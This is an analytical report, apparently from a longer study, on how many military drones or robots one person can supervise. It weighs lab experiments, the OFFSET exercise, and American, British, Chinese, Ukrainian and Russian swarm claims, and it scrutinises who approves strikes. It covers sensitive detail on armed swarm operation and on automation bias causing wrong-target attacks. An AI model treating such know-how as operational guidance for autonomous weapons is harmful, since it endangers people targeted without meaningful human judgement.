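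The claim that more than four aircraft would be problematic comes from this study, but in the words of Virginia Stouffer, a consultant who attended the presentation. The researchers' conclusion in their paper was narrower. They showed supervisors still pictures of a display for ten aircraft, and the supervisors worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that going from four aircraft to ten "would fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display. Nobody in that part of the study tried to supervise ten aircraft. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, said the number of aircraft one person can supervise depends on what the operator has to do and may differ from one kind of operation to another.

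A Coventry University study put the number of self-driving road vehicles per remote supervisor at five, according to the IoT M2M Council's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?*. This is similar to the figures for drones, but probably partly by coincidence, since a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and wait for help as a car often can.

### What counts as doing well enough

Fan-out depends on the required level of performance, which someone has to choose. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) shows how much that choice matters. Six experienced drone pilots wore headsets that displayed a small three-dimensional model of a city centre and supervised simulated drones inspecting five buildings. Each pilot did three seven-minute missions, one each with 5, 10 and 15 drones. The researchers paused each mission three times, hid the display, and asked which buildings had drones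 at work, how many drones had stopped, and what was likely to happen next.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (score up to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (score up to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (scale of 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected in total | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

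The totals in the last row follow from the averages above it. Fifteen drones covered well over twice as much wall as five, so a company that pays for inspected walls would choose fifteen. Five would be the better choice for someone who cared whether the pilot knew which drones were in trouble. Pilots lost most of that knowledge between five and ten drones, while output per drone hardly changed, so a manager who looked only at output would have missed the loss.

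The pilots rerouted individual drones to finish the job sooner when they had five, but with fifteen they mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alarms. One licensed pilot said he was comfortable with five but called fifteen something "I only do in a simulator." Two amateurs preferred fifteen because a fleet that size covered the most ground. Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, but Xu and colleagues' results fit the earlier finding that operators fail to notice problems before they run out of time to solve them.

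A military study in the review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues measured operators' performance by factors that included fuel use, delays and missed targets. By that measure, operators did best with two to four combat drones and much worse with more than about five. Most of the other studies in the review relied on an expert observer's opinion that the operator was coping, which makes their numbers hard to compare.

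### Groups that change size

Most experiments keep the number of vehicles fixed during a task, but a swarm in combat loses drones and may receive reinforcements. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how such changes affect the person watching. Its 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flying across the screen. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to say which colour it was and rate how hard they had worked.

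In one study, 16 people watched groups of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by no more than two between clips. These changes had little effect on accuracy, but people reported more effort after a decrease than when the number had stayed the same, as if they were still tired from the larger group. In the other study, 18 people watched groups of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. They were less accurate after the group grew by eight or more than when they had already been watching a group of the new size, and slightly more accurate after it shrank by that much. Several said that sudden increases made them panic.

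This suggests that an operator whose swarm doubles in the middle of a mission may briefly be less attentive than one who started with the larger number. The effect may be smaller for trained operators, and a real control station would report a missing drone automatically. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they expect real operators to spend more time giving tasks and dealing with unfamiliar problems, which their experiment didn't include.

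### Simulated attacks

Very few of these experiments asked anyone to decide whether a target was lawful. Pilots in the study by Xu and colleagues inspected buildings, and viewers in the one by Hunt and colleagues looked for a missing colour. Participants in Cummings and Mitchell's air-defence simulation did fire weapons, but the computer let them do so whenever an armed drone was over its assigned target at the scheduled time. The targets were diamonds on a map, labelled by priority, and participants did not have to work out whether a vehicle was military or who was standing next to it. An operator who can supervise fifteen aircraft under these conditions might need several minutes to judge one doubtful target.

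Small experiments are also bad at measuring rare mistakes. If twelve participants each approved 20 attacks and none of the 240 was wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.25 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an army that approved 10,000 attacks would hit about 125 wrong targets. To rule out a rate above one in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 approvals without a mistake, from participants who remained equally careful throughout.

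Simulators are better at showing which conditions make mistakes more likely. In one experiment that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, software proposed attack plans for several combat drones and was usually right. Operators got used to accepting its proposals, and under the higher levels of automation they destroyed more objects that weren't targets. Researchers who counted only how many drones each operator kept busy would have judged this a success.

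The same habit led to deaths during the invasion of Iraq. American Patriot crews had about 15 seconds to veto the system's decision to fire. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they admitted that they lacked training on such a complex system. They did not use the veto, and Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

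## What the American, British and Chinese demonstrations show

Armed forces and their contractors have flown swarms many times larger than the groups in laboratory studies. Public accounts often give the results as a ratio, such as one person to a hundred drones, but some of the drones may have been simulated, other people may have been working out of sight, and the one person may have decided very little. The figure also usually comes from whoever built or paid for the system.

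In October 2016, American fighter jets released 103 Perdix drones over California. The Pentagon announced the test the following January and said the drones made decisions together and adjusted their formation in flight. It also published film of them, which is good evidence that so many small aircraft could fly as a group. But film can't show how hard the human supervisors worked, and the drones carried no weapons, so the supervisors had no attacks to approve.

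DARPA's CODE program focused more on the supervisor, who had to decide whether to accept the aircraft's recommendations, but it flew only a few real aircraft and simulated the rest. In another early experiment, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes as a predecessor of OFFSET, two people controlled fifty real aircraft, or 25 each.

### Counting the vehicles at Fort Campbell

DARPA held OFFSET's final exercise in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an army base with a mock town of about 45 buildings. Raytheon BBN led one team and Northrop Grumman the other. Adams and colleagues, members of the Raytheon team, measured the workload of its two commanders. They know of no earlier data on one person deploying a swarm of real robots on a complex mission in a real urban setting.

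The team reports that swarms at the exercise had up to 139 aircraft, 44 ground vehicles and 100 virtual vehicles. The virtual vehicles were simulated, but the commander saw them on the same display as the real ones and gave them orders in the same way. The appendix lists the vehicles for fourteen of the team's twenty shifts, and the largest real swarm listed had 110 aircraft and 30 ground vehicles. The higher figures may come from one of the other six shifts.

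The researchers collected data during twelve shifts. Four used only virtual vehicles because the team spent one rainy day in a hotel conference room. The table shows the share of workload estimates that counted as overload in the other eight shifts.

| Shift | Real vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Commanders | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | 55 | 25 | 1 | 3.3% |
| 13 November | 74 | 20 | 1 | 2.2% |
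| 14 November | 93 | up to 118 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 November | 91 | 30 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, midday | 118 planned, later 81 | up to 125 | 1 | 6.1% |
| 17 November, afternoon | 31 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 18 November, morning | 27 | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| 18 November, afternoon | 140 | 50 | 2 | 0% (one commander measured) |

No lone commander had a hundred working real vehicles in any of these shifts. One was due to have 118 on 17 November, but the radio network kept failing. The team test-flew two aircraft, switched to virtual vehicles and finally restarted with 81 real ones. On 16 November, the commander had deployed 74 of 91 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 virtual vehicles, and the total deployed rose to 103, including at least 12 virtual ones. That total covers a two-hour shift, and the aircraft's batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so the 103 vehicles were not necessarily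 all active at once.

Some of the vehicles were virtual, and these gave the commander less trouble because they carried out their orders automatically and could not block one another. When the commander launched many real vehicles together, they often got in each other's way. Each one first tried to find its own way out, and if it stayed stuck, the commander could order it to move a short distance and plan a new route. Virtual vehicles therefore make a swarm larger while adding few of the problems that take up an operator's time.

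Later accounts give larger numbers. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, published in 2024, reports that Adams and her colleagues deployed up to 250 vehicles at once. But in the shift the researchers call the largest, the team had 190 vehicles, including virtual ones, and two commanders deployed 110 of them.

### How hard the commanders worked

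Both commanders wore a chest strap that recorded their heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up how they spoke. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate workload on a scale from 0 to 100, counting 60 or more as overload. Out of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 reached that level, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. That is 3.1 per cent of all the estimates. Adams and colleagues give 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the normal estimates alone.

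The true share of overload could be higher or lower than this figure. The researchers could not fit an eye tracker under the virtual-reality headset, so instead of measuring the commanders' visual workload they used a fixed average from a model of a person supervising one large drone. That estimate could not rise when there was too much to look at, though one commander said vision contributed more than anything else to the workload. The noise meter also failed during every shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values in a plausible range. On the other hand, stress raised the commanders' heart rates, which made their physical workload look higher than it was.

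Overload had little to do with the number of vehicles. The highest share of time overloaded in any shift was 9.5 per cent, for a commander in the hotel with only 26 virtual vehicles. The longest unbroken period of overload, four and a quarter minutes, came during the network failures on 17 November, when the commander had 30 virtual vehicles and was trying to issue orders while the system kept breaking down.

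On 16 November the team was performing for visitors and wanted to launch every vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving for half an hour, so the commander did not wait for blocked vehicles to free themselves. During the visit, 16 per cent of the estimates reached overload, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. The highest reading of the day came when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck and whether those returning had finished their tasks or been knocked out of the exercise.

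This fits the laboratory finding that a group order takes little effort while exceptions take a great deal. Starting a prepared mission plan was easy. One commander reported feeling very anxious at that moment, because a wrong signal could have serious consequences, but also "not really doing a lot." The same commander felt "red lined" when picking each vehicle by hand because the software could not be trusted to choose. In one shift, the software was assigning real and virtual aircraft to the same tasks. The commander had to pick out only the virtual ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew nearby.

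Low workload also doesn't show that a commander knows what the swarm is doing. Xu and colleagues tested their pilots' awareness directly, but the OFFSET researchers asked their commanders only about workload, stress and fatigue. The workload estimates could have stayed low because commanders missed problems and so didn't work on them. During one communication failure, when one commander recalled "flying blind," the team kept issuing orders although the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date.

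Both commanders had helped build the system and had worked on the project for four years, so most soldiers would probably do worse at first. But conditions were harder than they should be with a finished product. The team averaged 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week, with prototype equipment and a network that often failed. A trained soldier with reliable equipment might do as well as the commanders did, but nobody tested this in the exercise.

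### The people around the operator

Only the commander gave orders to the Raytheon team's swarm, but many other people kept it running. Someone else set up the dispatcher, the program that assigned vehicles to tasks. Safety spotters stood in the town, and other team members changed batteries. Aircraft disabled by simulated enemies could fly again only after a person walked through the launch area with a device that revived them. Another team member often told the commander which plan or tactic to use, down to the building to survey, so the commander didn't always make the decisions that the system left to a human.

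The Northrop Grumman team divided this work more formally. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, its own account, describes five roles:

- **The swarm commander** set the objectives, made the plan and changed it as the mission went on, but did not give orders to the swarm directly.
- **The swarm operator** turned the plan into tactics on a laptop, watched the results and advised the commander.
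- **The swarm health engineer** watched the network and the condition of individual vehicles, and tried to fix faults remotely.
- **The field operations officer** was responsible for launching, recovering and maintaining the vehicles, and for safety.
- **Field support staff**, eight or nine people at this exercise, did the physical work.

By the end of the exercise, the Northrop Grumman team was using 174 real vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, and reported that one operator controlled them. The vehicle count is plausible, since Adams and colleagues, whose team shared the town with Northrop Grumman's on the last day, counted 181 on its side. The number of vehicles per person depends on which people are counted as handling them.

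| People counted | Number of people | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| Operator only | 1 | 174 |
| Operator, commander and health engineer | 3 | 58 |
| The same, with the field operations officer | 4 | about 44 |
| Everyone in the five roles | 12 or 13 | about 14 |

The last row partly reflects the test conditions. The team expects to need fewer support staff as the technology improves, and says the field operations officer's job arose from the way DARPA ran the exercises and from the drones' short battery life. The division between commander, operator and engineer is more likely to last. After several exercises, the team had settled on roles that one person could each manage without being overloaded. In its experience, then, one person could not plan the mission, command the swarm and look after faulty vehicles without being overloaded, which supports Scharre's proposal to divide the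 work by function.

An army can also split the vehicles between several people, as in the hierarchy of 31 supervisors for 125 drones. The Raytheon team tried this on the last day, when one commander took the west side of its area and the other took the east. They disagreed about whether this reduced the workload. One said it did, because each could trust the other to look after half the area. The other said it added work, because they had to talk more and it was hard to tell whose orders had caused something near the boundary. The first commander's workload readings never reached overload, but the second had been responsible for starting the mission plan, and the team recorded no readings for the second.

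The Northrop Grumman team put more real vehicles under one operator than the Raytheon team did, but it published no measurements of that person's workload and wrote that a proper user study should follow once its software had matured. The Raytheon team measured workload but listed no shift in which one person had a hundred working real vehicles. Together, the results make it reasonable to believe that one well-supported expert can give orders to more than a hundred real robots, but nobody has measured how well that person would understand what the robots were doing.

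### What the OFFSET operators decided

In one example from the Northrop Grumman team, the operator set every available vehicle in motion with nine tactics and fourteen lines, points and areas drawn on a map. Three fixed-wing aircraft began scanning the town from above. A minute later, smaller aircraft started closer scans of three areas, and a minute after that the ground vehicles drove north along routes the operator had drawn. The operator had also marked no-go zones around trees missing from the software's map, and a place for aircraft to land when their batteries ran low. The operator therefore decided where the swarm went and what it looked for, with far less effort than steering 174 vehicles would have taken.

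Attacks played a much smaller part. The mission called for raids on buildings, but the ground vehicles couldn't locate themselves accurately enough to drive through the doors, so the team mostly took part in the reconnaissance phase. Attempts to engage simulated enemies often failed for the same reason. The claimed ratio of one operator to 174 vehicles therefore applies mainly to searching.

The search showed how quickly a swarm can produce information. In a run with 100 vehicles, cameras detected about 600 of the printed tags that stood for people and objects in the first 20 minutes, or 30 a minute. This result is better supported than most, because the software that recorded it belonged to the Navy centre that ran the exercise, not to the contractor. If every tag had been a possible target that took half a minute to check, keeping up would have taken 15 people. Many tags only marked buildings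 or gave clues, but even if one in ten had needed a decision about an attack, one person could not have kept up.

Nobody had to make those checks, because the software looked up each tag's identity in a table. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects might make more mistakes, and that this might add to the commander's work by an amount they couldn't predict. They had tried sending live video to the commander at earlier exercises, but it was of little use because the pictures were poor, the network could carry few of them, and vehicles inside buildings were out of contact. An officer who had to approve an attack on a real person through this system would often have had no usable picture.

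### The British Army's eight drones

The British Army's trials in 2026 were much smaller. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, reports that the army spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones and plans further trials in 2026 and 2027. Dstl tested two systems with the army, one from BlueBear, which belongs to the Swedish company Saab, and the other from a group of British companies led by Applied Intuition. The purpose was to help troops near the front with tasks such as reconnaissance.

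Dstl calls these the first British demonstrations of a swarm under collective control at a high level of technical readiness. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon, who is responsible for planning the army's future equipment, described true swarms as "groups of robots that are commanded as collaborative groups." By this definition, which is close to the one used here, eight drones are enough to form a swarm.

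The trials also had an advantage over OFFSET, because the soldiers who flew the swarm in the army's experiments had not built it. Their experience would be valuable evidence about whether ordinary operators can command a swarm as a whole, but Dstl has not published how many operators there were, what they decided or how well they did. Dstl also helped to develop the system it is reporting on. Even so, the army has access to more than ten years of its government's swarm research and is still learning with eight drones, five years after OFFSET flew more than a hundred. This suggests that the size of a demonstration is a poor guide to what soldiers can use.

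### American trials in 2026

American trials in 2026 involved more vehicles, but the published accounts rarely give enough detail to work out how many each person directed. Some of the largest may not have involved swarms. In April, soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division used 25 attack drones and two ground robots packed with explosives to clear a path through a defended position in Louisiana, according to News Anyway's *US Army's 101st Airborne Tested a Robotic Combined Arms Breach at JRTC* (2026). The drones struck bunkers, machine-gun positions and barbed wire before any infantry arrived.

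Colonel Ryan Bell, the brigade's commander, said the operation used 35 drones and just over 100 pounds of explosive, and cost less than three artillery barrages. His comparison did not include the soldiers who flew the drones. If each drone had its own pilot, the exercise shows that drones can replace soldiers at the most dangerous point of an attack, but not that one person can direct many drones.

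At Project Flytrap in Lithuania, nearly 1,000 people practised attacking with drones and defending against them, sometimes using "tens of drones at a time" (Military Times, *No sound of silence*, 2026). The ratio of drones to people doesn't show how many drones one person can control, since many of those present were there to shoot drones down or hide from them. The army's equipment testing may prove more useful. For the first time, it applied common standards, set by a Pentagon task force, to more than 20 systems. If the army did the same for swarm software, buyers could compare systems without relying on each manufacturer's figures.

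The US Army also held a live-fire demonstration in Germany in November that combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). The army was using the demonstration to consider how to organise future units.

Companies make more specific claims about the operator. Swarm Aero (2026), a Californian company, announced that one person had used its software to direct aircraft and boats at a US Navy experiment in Florida, from finding a target to attacking it and assessing the damage. Its chief executive spoke of operators commanding "dozens" of vehicles and other assets. The results in the same announcement list seven platforms and dozens of sensors, well within the range that operators have managed in laboratories.

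Swarm Aero also reports that all three live shots hit their targets. Three shots are too few to show that a weapon is accurate, because a weapon that hits 40 per cent of the time would still hit with all three in about one trial in sixteen. The company describes the sequence from detection to attack as autonomous but doesn't say who approved the shots, which matters more than the number of hits for judging the operator's authority.

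AeroVironment and Applied Intuition have demonstrated a swarm of Mayhem 10 drones, which can fly for more than 50 minutes and carry about 4.5 kilograms of equipment or explosives. The Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo reports that the drones divided the tasks and reacted to new threats without direct commands, while a person watched. The companies say a single operator sets the tasks for the swarm, but have not disclosed how many drones that operator can control. It is unclear from these descriptions whether a person would approve every strike, some or none.

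The OFFSET measurements are still the most informative American results, although they are five years old and come from unarmed robots. The Pentagon's orchestrator contest may eventually provide better evidence.

### Chinese television and the single soldier

On 20 January 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the National University of Defence Technology, which is part of China's armed forces. CCTV said "even a single person" could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched at the same time from several vehicles, according to an NDTV report based on the South China Morning Post. If each vehicle carries 48 drones, as some reports say, launching that many would take at least five vehicles and people to drive and load them.

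Engineers at the state electronics group CETC made the other claim, about their 96-drone swarm. In both cases the film shows much less than the speakers assert.

| | More than 200 drones | 96 drones |
|---|---|---|
| What the film showed | Researchers watching the status of several drones on a screen | Engineers describing their system |
| What the speakers asserted | One person can control the swarm, and the drones divide up reconnaissance, decoy, jamming and attack roles themselves | One person can control the swarm, and it can finish its mission with no signal |
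| What outside analysts accept | That China is testing swarms built around one soldier, rapid launch and automatic division of tasks | That the claim has some credibility |

The broadcaster said that one person *can* control more than 200 drones. That doesn't mean that one person did so in the test, and the film showed more than one researcher at work. The drones may well have flown as described. China has flown over 20,000 drones from one computer in a light show, so launching 200 would not be remarkable. Changing roles in flight in response to what the drones find would be a much greater achievement, but a picture of a status screen can't confirm that it happened.

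Xiang Xiaojia, one of the university's researchers, also told the broadcaster that in a test under electronic interference, drones with anti-jamming software could still plan their own routes and search an area together. This is a narrower claim than CETC's, because searching an area without a radio link is easier than completing an attack without one. The broadcaster added that the swarm had gained its abilities through long training in simulators and real flights, which suggests that programmers did not write all of its behaviour by hand.

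Outside analysts have had little to check. In *PLA Watch*, a newsletter from the Asia Society, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) attribute the figure of 200 to the broadcaster. They find it most noteworthy that China's armed forces have made drone warfare part of their annual training instead of holding occasional exercises. Earlier that month, for example, state television had shown a naval unit defending itself against several attack drones flying very low over the sea. Such training suggests that Chinese commanders take drones seriously, but it does not suggest that one soldier can direct 200 of them.

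Hosford finds the claims about the CETC system somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian companies say they have made similar advances in autonomous control. But those claims are also unverified, and the companies want to sell drones. An American team's 2021 report of one operator with 174 real vehicles is better support for the 96-drone figure. Control of 96 drones on a search would therefore be unsurprising, if it means giving orders to the group while other people keep it running.

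Neither Chinese claim covers who would approve an attack. The report on NDTV doesn't mention whether a drone needs a person's permission before it switches to attacking. A swarm that has lost its signal, as in CETC's claim, can't request permission or receive an order to stop. In 2022, China proposed banning weapons with a set of features, one of which is that they can't be stopped. Whether CETC's drones have that feature depends on how they are programmed to act when the link fails.

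## How swarms are used in combat in Ukraine

Swarms in combat have been far smaller than swarms in demonstrations. The best-documented ones fly in Ukraine with software from Swarmer, Serhii Kupriienko's company. The Wall Street Journal described them in September 2025, relying on the company and an unnamed senior Ukrainian officer. Slashdot's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* quotes the article at length. The officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight. Kupriienko said the company had tested the software with up to 25.

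Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines, about a year before the article appeared, and later used it to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. Analysts told the newspaper that this was the first known routine use of swarms in combat. Kryzhanivska noted, however, that some defence outlets wrote of "regular use" while others described tests or isolated cases. Both descriptions could be accurate if a few units used the software often and most never did.

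### A mission with three drones

In a common mission, one reconnaissance drone and two bombers attack a Russian trench. The bombers are large quadcopters that can drop 25 small bombs or grenades along the trench line, according to Cherevko (2025), in *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets*. The mission goes roughly as follows:

1. The operator chooses how many drones to send and of what types.
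2. The operator gives the drones a zone to search and a command to attack when they find an enemy position.
3. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers.
4. The bombers follow the route and settle between themselves which of them drops its bombs, and when.
5. If one drone runs low on battery, the others adapt.

The timing of a strike can matter more to the people in the trench than which bomber goes first, which makes little difference to them. A medic might arrive after the strike is ordered but before the bombs fall.

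Accounts conflict on the most important point, which is whether the operator sees the target before ordering the attack. The operator could give a command to attack "when it is spotted" either before the search or after the drones have found something. Cherevko says the operator gives the orders at the start and the drones then take over, including identifying the target. The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations* reports that the operator authorises an attack once a target has been identified. According to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, the operator uses the reconnaissance drone to find the target, and the bombers then attack it automatically.

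People at Swarmer have given different accounts of who decides what to strike. Kryzhanivska reported that, according to its developers, the decision to strike stays with the operator. Alex Fink, the American chief executive, described two procedures to AFP. In one, the drones fly to an area by themselves and pilots take over to attack. In the other, operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. Neither matches Kupriienko's example of ten drones ordered to find and strike any tanks in an area. Units may well use different procedures for different missions, in which case a count of missions is little help in estimating how often a person approved the target.

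### Three people for three drones

The officer also said that a standard mission takes three people with the software (a planner, a navigator and an operator) and nine without it. One crew can probably now do the work of three, but a mission with three drones still needs one person per drone, down from three.

The ratio improves only if the same crew can handle more drones. The table shows what would happen if a crew of three were always enough.

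| Drones | People at three per drone | One crew of three | Drones per person | Status of this group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 | The officer's usual mission |
| 8 | 24 | 3 | 2.7 | Other units, according to the officer |
| 25 | 75 | 3 | 8.3 | Company test |
| 100 | 300 | 3 | 33 | Test the company was preparing in 2025 |

The officer gave a crew size only for three drones, so the other rows are calculated from that figure. They also leave out the people who prepare the aircraft. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain. Suppose three of the six fly the mission and three look after the aircraft, and software lets one flying crew serve the whole group. The total for *n* drones falls from 6*n* to 3*n* + 3, so three drones need 12 people instead of 18, and a hundred need 303 instead of 600. As long as each drone needs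 its own ground crew, the software cuts the total by less than half, however large the swarm.

### Swarmer's figures in 2026

Swarmer listed its shares on the Nasdaq in March 2026 and raised about $15 million, so it now has reason to promote its technology to investors as well as armies. By its own count, that technology has been used in more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, Kryzhanivska reported in May 2026. SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, which followed the Wall Street Journal article, gave a figure of more than 10,000. If both figures are right, the technology was used in about 90,000 missions in the roughly eight months between the two reports, or about 375 a day. The officer's unit had taken about a year to fly a little over a hundred. The company may be counting every flight by any drone that carries its software, including drones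 flying alone.

Swarmer is a small business. *Ukrainian drone software developer Swarmer increased loss to $7.3 million* reports revenue of $216,400 for the second quarter of 2026, about 57 per cent more than a year earlier. The company spent $1.81 million on research and development in that quarter and $5.66 million on administration and sales. At 375 missions a day, it would have earned about $6 a mission. Revenue is a poor measure of use, because a young company may give its software away to gain experience and publicity. But customers were not yet paying for the software on anything like the scale that the mission count suggests.

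Kupriienko has also said that one swarm can include up to 690 drones, divided into groups. Kryzhanivska reported the same number in 2025 as the most units that could connect to the system at once, so it is probably a network capacity. No evidence has appeared that anyone has flown 690 drones together. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (August 2026), an opinion piece by Artem Veselov, still gave three, eight and 25 as the relevant sizes. Veselov thinks neither side has yet combined autonomy with large numbers.

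Ukrainian officials were more cautious than the company. In May 2026 Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP that swarms were "currently in the testing phase", eight months after the reports of routine use. He said there was a lot he couldn't say, so larger swarms may exist in secret. Andrii Lebedenko, the deputy commander-in-chief, called the projects "not large-scale" but growing. At a conference on drone autonomy in Lviv, the military expert Yury Fedorenko said that everyone he spoke to about swarms wanted to know where they were.

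### Other Ukrainian systems

Kupriienko estimates that one to two dozen Ukrainian companies are working on swarms. One of them, Sine Engineering, has supplied units with a system called Pasika ("apiary"). FPV drones with Pasika find their own way to a set area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until the operator, who picks the targets, tells them to strike. A National Guard soldier with the call sign Samosud told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for drones sent one at a time. The advantage comes from having several drones overhead when the attack begins.

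The Ukrainian government is promoting a simpler arrangement for cargo drones. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published in November, the operator marks an area on a map, and software plans collision-free routes for the drones. They take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with a click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. Lasar's Group, the bomber unit whose pilots each handle up to five aircraft, works in much the same way, and the pilot aims every strike.

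The ministry says cargo deliveries by the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, one of the first units to use the system regularly, doubled within a month. It doesn't say how many deliveries the battalion made, how large the groups were or whether the battalion also received more drones, so the software may account for only part of the increase. The drones also may not count as a swarm, since they can follow collision-free routes without adjusting to one another in flight.

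With this equipment, a person controls the last few minutes of a cargo flight, but that is a feature of the equipment and not a government rule on who must approve an attack. Practice differs among armed systems. With Pasika and in Lasar's Group, a person picks or aims at the target, while descriptions of Swarmer's missions conflict.

Ukraine may also use foreign swarm software. The New Times' *Artificial Intelligence Ready to Enter the Fight* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Ukraine would receive a swarm application from the drone software company Auterion by the end of 2025. Any compatible drone could join a swarm after a software update. Photographs in Militarnyi show an Auterion swarm being tested in Germany that December, but they are not evidence of use in combat.

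### The attack on the Russian airfields

Ukraine's most famous drone attack did not use a swarm. The 117 FPV drones that struck Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 had about one pilot each, based on the Ukrainian president's account. This is the same ratio as in Swarmer's usual mission, although it excludes the people who planned and supplied the attack.

People coordinated the attack in advance. Veselov credits the result to 18 months of preparation, which included choosing targets, using deception, and positioning the drones deep inside Russia. Each pilot then controlled only one drone, so the limits of one person's attention didn't restrict the size of the attack. An army can therefore carry out a large coordinated attack without a swarm if it can find enough pilots and knows where its targets will be.

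Both conditions are hard to meet. Planners can assign parked bombers to pilots well in advance, but they can't predict how an infantry assault will unfold. Veselov also points out that one exceptional operation is not a lasting capability, because the enemy learns how it worked. The attack is good evidence that software isn't the only way to coordinate a hundred drones, but it doesn't show that ordinary brigades could fly that many this way every week.

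### Russian groups

Russia launches hundreds of Shahed long-range attack drones, mixed with decoys, in a single raid, and news reports often call them swarms. According to Veselov, the drones generally follow assigned routes, and there is no public evidence that they redistribute targets after losses. The raids are still salvos, although some decoys may relay radio signals, which would be a step towards coordination.

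The Russian V2U attack drone comes closer to a swarm. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which mark its place in a queue. The leading drone attacks the most important target and the next one attacks the second most important. If the next drone sees the leader miss, it attacks the leader's target instead. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue and lead its followers to do the same, so the group attacks in an unplanned order. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which is more than 20 years old, also divides targets by priority when a crew fires several at once.

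Russia also claims to have a system much like Swarmer's. *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (Sputnik, April 2026) reported that the state corporation Rostec had tested groups of up to ten attack drones, based on its Supercam model, under one operator. The first drone to detect a target alerts the others, and they strike together. The developers say the onboard software can set the order of attack without the operator and decide which drone checks the damage. All of this is a manufacturer's claim about a test, published by Russian state media.

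AFP quotes a stronger conclusion from Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, who wrote in April 2026 that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat." But such a system may be a single drone, so her finding doesn't show that Russia has swarms at the front.

### What keeps the swarms small

Swarmer usually flies three drones in a group, probably for some reason other than the limits of its operators' attention. Kupriienko estimates that a pilot who controls each drone individually can handle around five, and some laboratory operators have supervised 15. Swarmer's group is smaller than either number, and three people oversee it. The simplest explanation is that one scout and two bombers may be enough for a trench, so a unit would gain nothing by sending more.

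Radio traffic is a limit that Swarmer has actually run into. Cherevko reports that at one stage its drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network. Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others. If each of *n* drones sends a separate update to every other one, a single round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages:

- 6 for three drones
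- 56 for eight
- 600 for 25
- 9,900 for a hundred.

Graicunas used this formula to count cross relationships between subordinates. The software spares the commander from managing these relationships, but the drones' radios still have to carry the messages they require. If each drone broadcasts one message to the whole group, the number of messages falls to *n*, as long as every other drone is within range and receives it.

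Jamming increases radio traffic because drones must repeat updates when packets are lost. Kupriienko told the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal that his system can cope with losing up to 90 per cent of data packets. If each packet has a one-in-ten chance of arriving and the losses are independent, a drone must send an update 22 times to have a 90 per cent chance that at least one copy gets through. He argues that jamming affects a swarm less than a single drone, because the drones can keep working together after losing contact with the operator and the links between them are much harder to block. If those links fail too, each drone stops synchronising with the rest and is left alone on the battlefield, without carrying out its last task.

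Launch crews set another limit. One team can keep only so many drones in the air, because the first will have to land while the team is still preparing later ones:

drones in the air = launch teams × flight time ÷ preparation time per drone.

If each drone can fly for 20 minutes and takes 4 minutes to prepare, a team can keep five in the air, so a swarm of a hundred needs 20 teams. Longer-lasting batteries or drones that need less preparation would reduce the number of teams, but better coordination software would not.

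Cost matters most when the drones don't come back. Sine Engineering estimates that a swarming attack drone costs $2,000 to $3,000, so losing 25 would cost $50,000 to $75,000, compared with $17,500 for 25 of the $700 FPV drones. Swarmer's bombers can return and fly again, which spreads their price over many missions. Cherevko still lists the higher price as a possible obstacle to buying swarms in large numbers.

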